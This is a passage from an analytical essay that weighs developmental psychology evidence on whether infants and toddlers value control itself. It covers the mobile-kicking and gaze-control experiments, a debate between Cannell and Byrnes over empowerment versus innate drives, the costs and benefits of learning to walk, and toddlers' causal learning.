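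A simpler explanation of the pauses is that the mobile's movement made Infant 104 freeze. Before he had any control over the mobile, he froze whenever the experimenter turned it. With the ribbons on, he froze each time his own foot set it going and did not start moving again until it had stopped. Sloan and colleagues attribute the pattern to two opposing forces, a drive to explore and a freezing response to unfamiliar movement. It is also unclear whether he gave up much reward by pausing, since the mobile was still turning for part of that time.

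If the pauses do serve a purpose, gathering information explains them better than exercising control does. *Coordination dynamics meets active inference*, which reports computer modelling of such infants, concludes that moments of stillness have "epistemic value", meaning that they help the infants learn how things work. An agent that sought information gain would stop now and then to compare what happens when it moves with what happens when it doesn't.

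### An explanation without reward or empowerment

Sloan and colleagues favour an explanation from coordination dynamics over one based on reward or empowerment. The field uses the mathematics of coupled moving parts to explain behaviour. On their account, the baby and the mobile form a single system that can switch abruptly from loosely connected to tightly coordinated, much as water freezes at a threshold temperature. The baby's discovery that it can make things happen arises from that switch.

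Kelso and Armin Fuchs had earlier written a model of this kind, which Fujihira and Taga set out and extend. The limb swings back and forth by itself, and the ribbon passes its movement to the mobile. A third quantity, δ, controls how fast the limb swings, and it changes according to

dδ/dt = a y² − κ δ

Here y is the displacement of the mobile, a is the strength of its effect on the baby, and κ is the rate at which the effect fades. A kick moves the mobile, its movement raises δ, and a higher δ speeds up the kicking, which moves the mobile more. This feedback loop reproduces the rise in kicking, though the equations contain no reward signal and no measure of information.

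The loop has the same effect whoever moves the mobile. That suits Watanabe's two-month-olds but not the three-month-olds, who moved less when another person was in charge. Fujihira and Taga therefore added a quantity v, which rises when limb and mobile move together and falls when they do not. The mobile's effect on the baby is now (a + v) y², with a set at 3. They also put in a setting, b, for the baby's age:

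τ dv/dt = x² y² − y² + b v − v³

In this equation x is the position of the limb, and τ makes v change slowly. When b is negative, v stays near 0, so any movement of the mobile speeds up the limb. When b is positive, v moves to one of two stable values, near +√b or −√b, which are about +3.9 and −3.9 when b is 15. A baby who controls the mobile ends up with a + v near 6.9 and speeds up, while a baby who watches somebody else's mobile ends up with a + v near −0.9 and slows down.

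Fujihira and Taga chose −5 and 15 for b because those values matched the two ages, so the model does not explain why babies change between them. It shows that a system can respond differently to its own effects without calculating its empowerment. But the model is compatible with the reward account, because a reward for control would also need something like v, a running comparison between the baby's movements and the mobile's.

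Neither this kind of model nor a simple reinforcement learner easily explains why babies keep kicking, or kick harder, after the ribbon comes off. In the Kelso–Fuchs equation, δ fades once the mobile is still. Fujihira and Taga report that when Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated a baby with ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to move the connected limb more but did not produce the sharp burst of movement that Rovee-Collier had seen just after disconnection. Sloan and colleagues think real babies expect the mobile to respond and are trying to make it respond again. That is plausible, but a baby could do this because it liked seeing the mobile move or because it liked controlling it.

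### Arousal and weak effects in the laboratory

Another explanation for late kicking is that babies get more agitated as a session goes on. Tcaci Popescu, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *6-Month-Old Infants’ Sensitivity to Contingency in a Variant of the Mobile Paradigm*, took this possibility seriously, partly because the effect had proved hard to reproduce outside infants' homes. When Rovee-Collier's own group moved to a laboratory in 1978, 70% of the babies had dropped out by the final phase, compared with 0 to 5% at home. One Japanese laboratory study kept 54 infants and lost 153, who cried, sucked their fingers, rolled over or grew drowsy. In another laboratory, 11 of 29 three-month-olds never reached the usual threshold for learning. When so many babies drop out, those who remain may be the ones who enjoy the task.

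The same team had already tested 104 infants aged four, six and eight months. In *Development of body knowledge as measured by arm differentiation in infants* (Jacquey, Tcaci Popescu and colleagues, 2019), one group could make a smiling cartoon face move on a screen by moving one arm, while a comparison group watched a replay of what another baby of their age had produced. Overall, the infants who controlled the face did not move their arms significantly more than the comparison group, though their activity rose faster.

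In the 2021 study, the researchers made the link between the infants' movements and their effects easier to notice. Six-month-olds wore a bracelet on each wrist, and a sharp movement of one arm made both bracelets light up and play tones for half a second. In the control group, the bracelets went off about as often, but at random. The analysis covered 37 of the 60 infants recruited. Infants who could trigger the bracelets moved about 54% more than the control group, excluding one extremely active control infant, and they moved the arm that worked more than the other arm. The difference began to appear within the first minute.

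The controls also became steadily more active and had caught up by the end of the five minutes. Arousal can therefore account for much of the rise over a session, but not for the early gap between the groups or the preference for the working arm. One weakness is that the researchers tested the control group after the other group had finished and did not assign infants to groups at random.

Tcaci Popescu and colleagues also found signs of the stop-and-go pattern, this time with a control group. Infants who controlled the light kept more of their very small movements as the session went on, while the largest movements of the arm that triggered it quickly became larger. The researchers suggest that the infants were testing whether they were the cause. They also mention the possibility that moving sharply and then resting is an efficient way to get a lot of stimulation for little effort. Because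 the light lasts half a second however hard the baby moves, an infant seeking reward has good reason to rest between movements.

In both experiments the infants' burst of activity levelled off after about a minute and a half. The researchers suspect boredom follows. If so, the infants are less like an agent that values control for as long as it lasts and more like White's description of effectance, in which interest fades when there is nothing left to discover.

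### Anger when control stops

If infants value control, losing it should upset them. *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy* (Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis, 1990) tested 80 infants, 20 each at two, four, six and eight months. For 48 of them, pulling with one arm produced a display of pictures and sound. The other 32 were yoked controls, who got the display without controlling it. The infants with control pulled more and more often, and then the experimenters switched the display off. A companion paper, *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants* (Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan, 1990), examined infants' facial expressions in a study with the same design.

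Later work by this group and others established anger as the typical response. *A framework for infants’ emerging affect-cognition interface* (2026) describes how infants who have learned to produce an event try to regain it when it stops, and show mainly anger if they cannot. It groups anger with interest as feelings that accompany approach, whereas sadness accompanies withdrawal. *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026) found a similar pattern in the sounds made by three-month-olds in Tajikistan. The infants made more positive or neutral sounds than negative ones while they were learning to move a mobile by kicking. When kicking no longer worked, they made negative sounds much more often, and those sounds lasted much longer.

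In all these experiments the infants lost the pleasant event along with their control over it. Infants in a yoked group lose the same pictures and sounds without having controlled them, so missing the display cannot alone explain any extra anger among the infants who had control. That extra anger could still come from a broken expectation. Similarly, a hungry rat whose lever stops delivering food is worse off than a rat that never had a lever, and we can explain this without assuming that the rat valued the lever itself.

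A better test removes the infant's control but keeps the pleasant event. Researchers have tried this with infants who had learned to produce a stimulus. One group then stopped receiving the stimulus, while another kept receiving it at times unrelated to what they did. The two groups showed different amounts of sadness, so infants respond differently to losing control than to losing the stimulus. But the difference in sadness does not establish which loss makes them angry.

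Even this test has a flaw, because a stimulus that arrives at random is harder to predict as well as impossible to control. A project recorded on Grantome, a database of research grants, set out to separate the effects of predictability and control. It planned to assign infants at random to a period in which the stimulus became less predictable, less controllable or both, and then compare their behaviour and emotions. If infants were just as angry when the stimulus was predictable but beyond their control, the case for control as a reward would be much stronger than it is from the original anger studies alone.

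### Control by gaze

Kicking is an imprecise way for a baby to show a preference. Infants can aim their eyes much earlier than their hands, and researchers can now use eye trackers to let them control events on a screen by looking.

In *Infants in Control*, Wang, Bolhuis and colleagues (2012) showed a red disc to 24 six-month-olds and six eight-month-olds. About 0.6 seconds after an infant looked at the disc, a sound played and a picture of an animal appeared beside it for a second and a half. Infants soon learned to look early at the spot where the picture would appear. By the third picture they were significantly faster, and on 48% of occasions they shifted their gaze too early to be reacting to the picture. In a second experiment, 33 infants saw two identical discs, only one of which worked. They looked back and forth between the picture and the working disc more than between the picture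 and the one that did nothing. Of 25 adults who tried the same task without instructions, only nine worked out what the discs did.

So six-month-old infants learn very quickly what their actions cause, which makes it less likely that they act from blind habit. But the experiment gives little support for the idea that control was the reward. The infants looked longer at the animals than at the disc, although the disc was always there and each animal soon vanished. Gopnik's infants, by contrast, barely glanced at what they had produced. A baby who liked animal pictures would also prefer the working disc, and the study had no yoked group.

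Bednarski, Rothmaler and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Infants in Control*, doubted that the mobile studies had shown control. They argued that increased kicking can result from reinforcement, and that the burst after disconnection may be frustration, since another study had found that it was not specific to the leg that had worn the ribbon. They wanted to see infants adjust an action to changing circumstances.

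The analysis included 45 infants aged six to ten months. In each trial, an infant saw a picture for five seconds, with two interesting objects in opposite corners (either top left and bottom right, or top right and bottom left). A plain colour then covered the picture, and wherever the infant looked, a small square of the cover disappeared. Once the infant had uncovered a fifth of the picture, or after 30 seconds, the screen froze for five seconds and looking had no further effect.

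For each phase, the researchers calculated a score by subtracting the time infants spent looking at the other two corners from the time they spent looking at the two corners with objects, then dividing by their total time looking at the screen. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the infant looked only at the corners with objects. The average score was 0.28 while the picture was visible and 0.19 while infants were uncovering it, rising from 0.15 in the first half of the uncovering phase to 0.22 in the second. The average was still 0.19 on the frozen screen, and it barely changed when the researchers excluded looks at parts of the objects that were already visible.

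Bednarski and colleagues conclude that the infants had learned what their gaze did and directed it to where they expected to find the objects. More simply, infants may look at the place where they last saw something interesting, whether or not looking removes the cover. The rise during the uncovering phase seems to count against this, but more of the objects was showing by the second half, and visible pieces attract infants' gaze. The researchers excluded looks at visible pieces only for the frozen screen. A control group whose cover came off by itself would help to distinguish the two explanations.

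If their conclusion is right, it is still hard to explain by a drive for control alone. Every part of the cover responded to the infants' gaze in the same way, so plain background offered as much control as the objects did. As Bednarski and colleagues point out, infants who merely enjoyed the effect of their gaze would have had no reason to favour the corners with objects. These infants seem to have used control to see something they liked. They may also have enjoyed the control itself, but the experiment could not measure that.

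### How to tell the explanations apart

Several reward-first explanations of the mobile experiments are still possible. The mobile may be pleasant to watch. Control may have become a secondary reward, because crying has brought milk and company since birth. Infants may want to learn how the mobile works. Control may also be an innate reward, which is the middle view.

Secondary reward looks the least likely of these, because young babies are poor at applying what they learn to new situations. In studies that Jacquey, Baldassarre and colleagues review, three-month-olds who had learned to move a mobile by kicking did not kick to move it a day later if researchers had replaced more than two of its hanging objects. For two-month-olds, replacing more than one was enough. Babies whose learning is so tied to particular objects seem unlikely to have learned from crying and being fed that having effects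 is good in general. The argument isn't decisive, because a day's delay also tests memory, and infants cope better when the change comes immediately.

Singh's experiment with rats in two compartments suggests a design that could separate most of the other explanations. Infants would see a screen divided into two halves. On the left, a picture would appear each time the infant glanced at a disc. On the right, similar pictures would appear automatically at the same rate, each after a warning tone, for as long as the infant was looking at that side. The pictures would then be equally frequent and predictable on both sides, but infants could control when they appeared only on the left.

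If infants only like the pictures, or are only excited by them, they should have no lasting preference. If they want information, they may prefer the left until they have worked out what the disc does, and should then lose interest in it. If they value control, they should keep choosing the left long after their reactions have stopped getting faster. The experimenter could then move the working disc to the right and let the pictures on the left appear by themselves. Infants acting from habit would keep looking left, while infants who wanted control would start looking right.

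This design would not show whether a lasting preference for control was innate or learned. To find that out, researchers would have to compare infants with different histories, such as those whose parents respond quickly to their cries and those whose parents respond slowly. If control is a secondary reward, infants whose parents respond quickly should value it more. Fujihira and Taga attribute the change between two and three months to brain development, but a three-month-old has also had another month of being fed, held and talked to when it cries, so age alone is weak evidence either way.

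## Infants who learn to grasp, stand and walk

A baby who kicks to move a mobile tied to its leg with a ribbon has discovered a connection that an experimenter set up and that evolution cannot have prepared it for. By contrast, nearly every healthy infant learns to grasp, stand and walk, and these skills have always been so useful that natural selection may have given infants a specific drive to do each one. If so, learning to walk is evidence for a few innate drives and not for a general drive to gain influence.

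### One signal or many drives

Jacob Cannell and Steven Byrnes, who both write about the brain and AI safety, argued about this in posts and comments in 2022. Cannell set out an empowerment-first view in his essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, mainly to support a proposal for AI systems that empower people. He derives the human desires for power, knowledge, status and fun from empowerment. The main exceptions he allows are sexual attraction and the love and empathy that tie people to family and allies.

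Cannell's argument starts from how long people take to reproduce. He puts the time from birth to reproduction at 32 years, or about a billion seconds, and the brain's fastest synchronised rhythms run at about 100 cycles a second. A brain that planned directly for offspring would therefore have to look about 100 billion cycles ahead, which he thinks no brain could do. Having more options helps with almost any distant goal, so a brain could pursue options instead and get feedback much sooner.

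According to Cannell, infants choose actions mostly for the information and control they bring. A newborn cannot control its own arms, so it begins there. Later it discovers that its parents' beliefs affect what it can do, and it tries to influence those too. Cannell argues that the learning signal could not distinguish the position of a limb from the opinion of a parent, since both are hidden facts that matter to the child's future. If so, the wish for status would have the same origin as the wish to move one's fingers.

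Byrnes agrees that the cortex starts with almost no knowledge and has to learn. But a learner needs a reward signal, and he thinks the brainstem and hypothalamus, older regions beneath the cortex, compute it from many separate innate drives. On his view, babies want to grasp, stand and walk before they have any reason to think these skills are useful. Other desires, such as his own desire for money, come from experience.

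Cannell and Byrnes disagree less than this suggests. Byrnes guessed that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of code, and Cannell thought that reasonable. So Cannell allows for more than one drive, but he claims that one general signal explains most of what people learn to want, including motor skills and status. Byrnes thinks motor skills and status each have drives of their own.

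### What a baby can know about its future

Byrnes objects that an infant has no way to work out what will empower it. He imagines deciding whether to carry lock picks. They would help if he were locked out, but they would look suspicious if the police searched him, and they take up room in his pocket. They probably give him more options in a city, but probably not on a remote mountain. An adult can at least guess where he will spend the afternoon, but a newborn "choosing" which skill to practise knows nothing about the situations it will face when it is older.

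Nobody can compute empowerment exactly over long periods, because there are too many possible sequences of actions. An agent with only five actions has about 9.8 million possible sequences of ten actions and about 95 trillion sequences of twenty. Cannell's essay acknowledges this limit and relies on approximations.

Cannell replied that an estimate of empowerment depends on what the agent knows at the time. A newborn's estimates would concern things like steadying its limbs, moving its head and making sounds. Byrnes answered that a defender of the general drive then has to show that the infant has come to expect that practising a skill will empower it, not just that the skill is empowering.

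This does not rule out a narrower version of Cannell's view. In the mobile experiments, babies learned within minutes that one movement had an effect and another did not. A drive for influence over the next second or two could reward a baby for using that knowledge, but not for practising something that becomes useful only months later.

Even over a second or two, an infant has to learn what its actions do before it can compare how much influence they give. Cannell makes this point himself, and suggests that an intelligent agent seeks surprise first and then control. So in the earliest weeks, the motive he describes is closer to information gain than to empowerment.

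### Wings, reflexes and rats without a cortex

Neither newborn bats nor newborn humans can fly, so flapping their arms is useless to both. Byrnes points out that bats nevertheless do it constantly, while human babies never do. He thinks curiosity might explain a few flaps but not so much practice. Cannell attributes the difference to anatomy, arguing that the same search for control leads to flapping with a bat's long arms and flailing with a baby's short ones. Programs with objectives related to empowerment have learned to run, walk, hop and flip in simulated bodies, without any reward for doing so.

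Cannell also conceded that bats may be born with some wiring for a simple flap, which practice then improves. This is close to Byrnes's view, although wiring for a movement does not explain why the animal keeps repeating it. Neither offered observations of bats, and Byrnes's argument depends on his assumption that a young bat would flap even if it grew up away from other bats.

Human newborns have some ready-made movements. They grip a finger placed in the palm, fling out their arms when startled, and make stepping movements when an adult holds them upright. Byrnes takes the stepping as a sign that a general learning signal cannot fully explain walking. Adolph, Hoch and Cole (2018), in *Development (of Walking)*, point out that fetuses already move their legs, and that in rats and chicks the spinal cord produces alternating patterns earlier still. After birth, infants also kick their legs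 alternately while lying down. *Daily Quantity of Infant Leg Movement* credits Esther Thelen and her colleagues with explaining, in the 1970s and 80s, how this kicking leads to walking.

However, a reflex differs from a drive in that it supplies a movement but no reward for making it. A baby could be born able to step and discover only later that stepping is worth doing. So the reflexes show that infants have some innate knowledge of how to move, which Cannell can accept, but they are weak evidence about what infants want.

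Cannell insisted that humans clearly learn to stand and walk, and he is right that practice matters. Adolph and colleagues describe experiments in which infants randomly assigned to a few minutes of daily stepping practice or gentle posture training walked earlier. Infants whose caregivers restrict their movement, for example by binding them in a cradle, reach such skills later. In some cultures, infants skip crawling or crawl only after they can walk. But Byrnes thinks infants learn to walk because they already want to, and the effect of practice is compatible with that.

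Byrnes also pointed out that a rat can still move more or less normally after its cortex is removed. Cannell replied that animals with larger brains depend more on the cortex, and that humans depend on it for almost everything. His reply is reasonable, and being able to move normally is not the same as wanting to move. Rats without a cortex also still play with each other, which Byrnes mentioned when discussing fun, and this is better evidence. Animals seek out play, so at least one motive of this kind does not need the cortex to estimate an animal's future options.

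### A learner with extra rewards

Byrnes then asked Cannell to imagine two learners with identical bodies. Both receive a general reward for influence, but one also receives extra rewards for a few skills that suit its body, such as standing. Byrnes expects that learner to learn faster and more reliably, particularly at the start. If so, natural selection should have favoured brains with such extra rewards.

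A simplified example shows why the advantage could be large. Suppose that walking requires five skills, and that a beginner gets each one right by chance on one try in ten. The beginner will get all five right together about once in 100,000 tries. If each skill brings its own reward, so that the beginner can learn them one at a time, it takes about 50 tries. The real difference would be much smaller, because influence comes in degrees. A baby who can stand but not walk can already see and reach more than one who can't stand.

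Cannell had already answered a shorter version of this argument. He said that humans learn to walk too slowly for there to have been strong selection for learning it quickly, and that the brainstem has no room for separate rewards for everything people can learn to do. The slowness doesn't prove much, since infants might take even longer without extra rewards. The lack of room is a good objection to innate rewards for ballet or typing, but Byrnes proposes them only for a few skills that the whole species shares.

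His thought experiment is the strongest of his theoretical arguments, though it concerns what would be useful, not what anyone has found in a brain. Both learners in it receive the general reward, so it doesn't show that infants lack the general drive. If it succeeds, it supports the middle view, that specific drives are worth adding to a drive for influence.

### Why good crawlers start to walk

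Learning to walk seems at first to leave infants worse off. *The Costs and Benefits of Development* (Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda, 2014) describes what they lose. Experienced 12-month-old crawlers judge slopes to within two degrees and drop-offs to within a centimetre, and they avoid or back down the ones they can't manage. New walkers of the same age stepped over the edge of a 50-degree slope on 75% of trials and over a 90-centimetre drop on 50%, and an experimenter had to catch them.

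On flat ground, walking turns out to be a much better bargain. Karen Adolph and her colleagues at New York University filmed infants playing freely with a caregiver nearby. Jarrett (2012), in *Why do toddlers bother learning to walk?*, gives the size of the study as 151 infants, aged 11 to 19 months. The toddlers averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour, according to *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, the paper that reported the results. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda compare the experienced crawlers with the new walkers:

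| Average at 12 months | Experienced crawlers | New walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time in motion | 20% | 33% |
| Steps per hour | 636 | 1,456 |
| Metres per hour | 100 | 297 |
| Falls per hour | 17 | 32 |

New walkers fall nearly twice as often as crawlers, but they also move much more. On average, crawlers fall 17 times per 100 metres and new walkers about 11 times. Per hour of actual movement, crawlers fall about 85 times and new walkers about 97. Adolph's group suggests that infants start walking partly because they have little reason not to.

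Walking also increases what an infant could do. While in motion, crawlers covered about 500 metres an hour and walkers about 900, or 1.8 times as far. On an open floor, an infant who moves 1.8 times as fast can reach about 3.2 times as much area in a given time. If she could reliably reach every spot she chose, that would add about 1.7 bits to her potential empowerment, though her falls reduce the gain. Walking also frees her hands, and at 13 months walkers carried objects 43 times an hour, compared with six times for crawlers. Walkers can see the whole room as they move, whereas crawlers see mostly floor.

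These benefits begin almost at once, so an infant doesn't need to foresee them to learn from them. That weakens Byrnes's objection in the case he cares about, because a drive for short-term influence would be enough to keep a new walker walking. The benefits fit a reward-first account equally well, because new walkers fetched distant objects 12 times an hour and crawlers four times, so a baby who likes toys has good reason to prefer walking.

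But the benefits of walking cannot explain an infant's first steps, because she has not experienced them yet. Adolph and Tamis-LeMonda say that, to their knowledge, nobody knows what prompts those steps, and suggest a mixture of chance experience, imitation, encouragement and evolutionary pressure. A wish to be upright would also explain them, and one of their observations is consistent with this. When experimenters placed new walkers on their hands and knees at the top of a steep slope, about half the time the infants stood up and walked over the edge, although a few weeks earlier they had slid down safely. An agent that wanted only to get around would have kept sliding. But perhaps these infants did not realise that they couldn't walk down, since more experienced walkers do go back to crawling on steep slopes.

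Small motorised carts, which some infants can drive before they can walk, might help separate the two explanations. If infants want to stand because it helps them get around and reach things, those with a cart should try to pull themselves up less often. If they have an innate wish to be upright, the cart should make little difference. Researchers would need to count attempts to stand rather than compare the age of first steps, because sitting in a cart also gives the legs less exercise, which could itself delay walking.

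### Walking to nowhere in particular

*Increasing the cost of movement*, a 2019 conference abstract, reports that about 60% of infants' walks end near no obvious destination. The infants step on the spot, or set off and then stop in the middle of the room. If they walked mainly to reach toys and people, most of their walks would end near a toy or a person. Adolph and colleagues report that between 30% and 50% of toddlers' walks last only one to three steps, and that 73% of their paths are curved.

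In *It's the journey, not the destination*, Justine Hoch and colleagues tested whether infants need somewhere to go in order to walk. They put some 15-month-olds in a room with toys that encourage movement, such as a stroller and a ball, and others in a room with no toys. Caregivers were present but did not interact with the infants. In the room with toys, most walks involved a toy, yet infants in both rooms walked the same amount. Adolph told Chodosh (2019) that toddlers took about 4,000 steps an hour when their caregiver was not playing with them, compared with the usual 2,400.

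Infants do not walk only to get things, since they walk just as much in an empty room. In a room with objects, some walks that look aimless may have begun with a goal, because a toddler can set out for a ball and forget about it on the way. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors* also found that infants direct more of their behaviour at particular targets as they become more mobile.

The empowerment formula predicts different behaviour from what the toddlers showed. An agent on the grid of squares has more empowerment in the middle of a room than in a corner, and programs that maximise empowerment do move to the centres of rooms. Toddlers often stop there too, but they soon set off again. An agent that maximised only potential empowerment, and already knew the room, would have no reason to leave. If toddlers were maximising empowerment, the toys should also have mattered more, because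 a room full of things to push and throw offers more influence than an empty one.

The toddlers behave more like agents that enjoy moving, or that want to find out what their legs can do. A defender of empowerment could say they are practising a skill that will give them far more influence later, and with practice infants do walk farther and fall less as the months go by. But a one-year-old cannot foresee that benefit, so while it explains why natural selection favoured restless toddlers, it does not explain what makes a toddler restless.

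### Three sources of behaviour and the evidence for each

Byrnes proposed three possible explanations for cases where most people do something that increases their empowerment. They may have an innate drive to do it, as with sex. They may have learned from experience that it leads to good things, as when someone checks the weather forecast before going out. Or they may have worked it out by reasoning or picked it up from their culture, as when people avoid prison without ever having been there.

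However, a child might learn to seek status either because status has brought sweets and comfort, or because it has brought influence, which a general drive then rewards. Showing that a behaviour is learned therefore doesn't decide between the reward-first and empowerment-first accounts. Evidence that a behaviour has its own innate drive would count against Cannell.

Byrnes lists five kinds of evidence for an innate drive. The first is that very young or simple animals show the behaviour before they could have learned it. Baby mice run for cover the first time they see a bird-like shape overhead, and Cannell agreed that this reaction is probably innate. The second is that the benefit comes too late for the animal to learn from it. The third is that the behaviour is heritable, and the fourth is that people still do it when it gives them no advantage, as when they get angry with a fictional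 character. The fifth is an involuntary expression, such as laughter during play, or a dedicated brain circuit, such as the one for hunger, which researchers can switch on by injecting a particular brain chemical.

Play-fighting meets several of these tests. Young animals play-fight years before they need to fight in earnest, even if they have never seen a real fight. They also have special signals for it, such as a dog's play bow. Cannell answered with observations of his dog and cat. At first, each was about as likely to attack the other. The cat gradually learned that it nearly always lost when they wrestled, and began to run away or to ambush the dog from places where it could escape. Cannell thinks it had learned that being pinned down leaves it with few options.

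That explains the cat's tactics well, but as Byrnes pointed out, it doesn't explain why the animals start a fight when they could be lying down. A cat that cared only about keeping its options open would stay out of the dog's reach. Cannell also conceded that general empowerment doesn't explain why both animals hold back from hurting each other, and suggested that they have something like empathy. The cat could still be playing for the information, or for the pleasure of getting better. An innate drive to play seems more likely than a general drive for control, particularly since rats without a cortex still play.

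The case of status is much less clear. Byrnes relies mostly on heritability. He believes that some people care far more about status than others, and that this difference depends partly on genes and very little on family or intelligence. He argues that this pattern would be hard to explain if people sought status only because it is useful. Cannell replied that genes could affect general settings, such as how much a child values information compared with control, and that a child who cares more about control will learn to care more about status.

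Cannell has the stronger argument. Moore and Shenk (2016), in *The heritability fallacy*, explain that a trait's heritability "does not inform us about what causes" it, and *Heritability is a poor, if not unhelpful, measure* (2022) rejects using heritability to measure nature against nurture. If people defer to the tall, tall children will find that seeking status works, and may come to enjoy it. A love of status would then be partly heritable even if nobody had an innate drive for it. Byrnes also said he knew of no brain region that makes people feel high in status when stimulated, so his case on status lacks the direct evidence he has for hunger and play.

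### Whether an approximation to empowerment is enough

Byrnes accepts that innate drives tend to increase people's options, and says that together they approximate a drive for empowerment. Fear of heights, for example, helps people avoid falls that would usually leave them able to do less. But he thinks no part of the brain measures empowerment itself.

In the comments on Cannell's essay, Byrnes had asked whether Cannell meant that people want empowerment and learn that status brings it, or that they have an innate wish for status, which evolved because status tends to empower those who have it. Cannell mostly accepted the evolutionary reading, arguing that empowerment is complex and brains can only approximate it. In the later exchange he said that the status drive is not innate, and that children learn it through a general empowerment signal. This is a different theory, because if the wish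 for status is innate, the reward-first account is right about the signal that children learn from, and empowerment only helps to explain why the signal evolved.

So Byrnes's point counts against empowerment as a mechanism, to the extent that his evidence for specific drives is good, but not against the evolutionary claim. It is also consistent with the weak "as if" hypothesis of Salge and colleagues.

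Byrnes thinks the remaining claim is nearly empty. Fear of heights also approximates a drive to have descendants, and it is simpler to say that it stops people from falling off cliffs. This is slightly unfair, because empowerment can suggest where to look for drives. For example, it predicts that animals will dislike restraint even when it does them no harm. But where influence and reproduction conflict, human drives often favour reproduction. Cannell described the exceptions to empowerment as almost entirely about sex, and Byrnes added raising children and helping relatives. New parents give up sleep, money and freedom, and many want another child. We would expect this if natural selection favoured influence only as a common means to having descendants.

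An approximation also goes wrong in conditions unlike those in which it evolved. A visitor on the glass floor of a tower may be terrified even though she knows she is safe. Fear of heights evolved to protect people's options, but it can also reduce them, as when someone turns down a good job because it is on the fortieth floor. The mouse's alarm is just as crude, since any dark blob expanding in the upper part of the mouse's view sets it off. Neither the fear nor the alarm depends on a fresh estimate of what the person or animal will be able to do next. A general drive for influence could still exist alongside such reactions, and toddlers and monkeys may well have one.

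If people do have such a drive, it cannot value every option equally. A reader of the exchange imagined a button that would give him a hundred new ways to be tortured, each available whenever he chose. Pressing it would increase his empowerment, because he could bring about a hundred more distinguishable outcomes, but he would not press it. A button that offered a hundred new pleasures would strongly tempt him, even though, by the formula, it would increase his empowerment by the same amount.

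## Children who choose between machines they can and cannot control

Gopnik argues that learning what causes what and gaining empowerment are so closely connected that each leads to the other. If so, a drive for control would help to explain how children come to understand the world. Older children, and not only babies with mobiles, should then show this drive when they can choose between things they control and things they don't.

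### Causes as things an agent could use

Gopnik starts from the interventionist definition of a cause, which is influential in philosophy and computer science. Under this definition, X causes Y if changing X from outside would change Y. Waismeyer, Meltzoff and Gopnik (2015), in *Causal learning from probabilistic events in 24-month-olds*, give the example of nicotine stains on smokers' fingers. The stains help to predict lung cancer, but a hand-washing campaign wouldn't prevent it, while an anti-smoking campaign could, because smoking is a cause.

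On this definition, a cause is something that an agent could in principle use to control something else. Gopnik doubts that learners discover a single causal structure in the world the way they discover the layout of furniture in a room. A collision between billiard balls and a wish that leads someone to act may have nothing in common except that changing one thing changes another. People can also create causes. A gas pedal controls a car's speed only because engineers connected the two, and an email about a class can bring a hundred people to one room at four o'clock.

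She then argues that learning causes and seeking control help each other. Someone who learns what causes what can bring about more results, and someone who looks for actions with varied and reliable results will discover causes along the way. For example, an infant who finds that moving a stick moves whatever it touches can later use a stick to pull in a toy. Seeking control might also make learning easier. In the standard theory, learners compare causal hypotheses with the evidence, but there are far too many hypotheses to check. A child could begin by noticing which actions make a difference.

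Gopnik says that an accurate causal model will "necessarily" increase empowerment, but this doesn't follow from the original formula. A reliable light switch gives a visitor 1 bit of empowerment before she has found out what it does, because the formula depends on how the light would respond and not on what she knows. Learning what the switch does increases only what she can do on purpose. Some causal knowledge doesn't increase even that, such as knowing that the moon causes the tides, because nobody can use it to change them and a sailor can plan around them with just a tide table.

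An agent can also gain empowerment without learning anything, for example by walking from the corner of a room to the middle. Yiu and colleagues partly allow for this, since they say people can gain empowerment by changing the world as well as by understanding it.

Yiu and colleagues also concede that real actions can differ from the "ideal interventions" in the definition. An ideal intervention on X must not itself result from the things under study, and must affect Y only through X. A man who opens his umbrella whenever the sky darkens will find that opening it goes with rain, and could wrongly conclude that it causes rain. The empowerment formula avoids this mistake by treating actions as random draws, but a child could make it by tracking only which actions go with which outcomes, a short cut that Yiu and colleagues suggest. An agent can also have useful control and a false theory of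 why it works. If a patient recovers after taking a pill because she expects it to work, taking the pill gives her some control over her health, but she is wrong about the drug.

### What two-year-olds learn from watching

In a 2012 experiment by Andrew Meltzoff, Anna Waismeyer and Gopnik, two-year-olds watched an adult do the same thing to two objects, only one of which produced an effect some distance away. On their turn, the toddlers used the object that worked and looked to where the effect would happen before it did. As Yiu and colleagues describe it, the adult pushed a toy car against a block and a light came on. Other toddlers saw the car move by itself. They learned to look towards the light when the car reached the block, but they didn't push the car to turn the light on.

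Bonawitz, Ferranti and colleagues (2010), in *Just do it?*, found an even sharper contrast. A hidden assistant slid a block along a track so that it seemed to move by itself, and a toy plane lit up and spun whenever the block touched a base. After several repetitions, 16 of 18 toddlers (average age 24 months) and 16 of 18 preschoolers (47 months) looked at the plane in anticipation. The experimenter then gave the child the block and asked, "Can you make the toy go?" Within a minute, 10 of those 16 preschoolers pushed the block to the base, but none of the 16 toddlers did. After a hint, 14 toddlers did so, but none looked at the plane to see whether it would start. All the children happily turned the plane on once the experimenter showed them how, so the toddlers weren't bored by it.

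These results support Gopnik's idea that children first understand causes as things people do, and only later as relations between events in general. But toddlers do not always need to see someone act. They also succeeded in the block experiments when objects touched directly, or when the adult described the event with phrases such as "make it go". Muentener, Friel and Schulz (2012), in *Giving the Giggles*, found that two-year-olds could learn from an event that happened by itself if its outcome was psychological rather than physical. Toddlers can also suspect a cause when they have seen no one act, although they look for it in something they can press. In *Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events*, 13 of 16 toddlers first reached for a nearby button after a light flashed for no visible reason, compared with 6 of 16 who had seen an adult's action that could explain the flash.

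A defender of the action-first theory could reply that a child who sees a ball roll into another imagines pushing it. *The case of CAUSE* suggests such a mechanism, in which seeing a moving object activates the brain's representation of an action. But then seeing the block slide by itself should have had the same effect, and it didn't.

The experiments are also better evidence of what toddlers can learn than of what they want. Waismeyer and colleagues showed 32 two-year-olds two objects that could release a marble from a machine. One worked on four of six tries and the other on two of six, and 23 of the toddlers chose the better one, which shows good causal learning. Toddlers like marbles, so they could have chosen it for the reward, but an agent that wanted only influence would make the same choice. If the alternative is to do nothing and get no marble, the better object gives about 0.47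 bits of control over whether a marble appears, and the worse one about 0.20.

### The star machines

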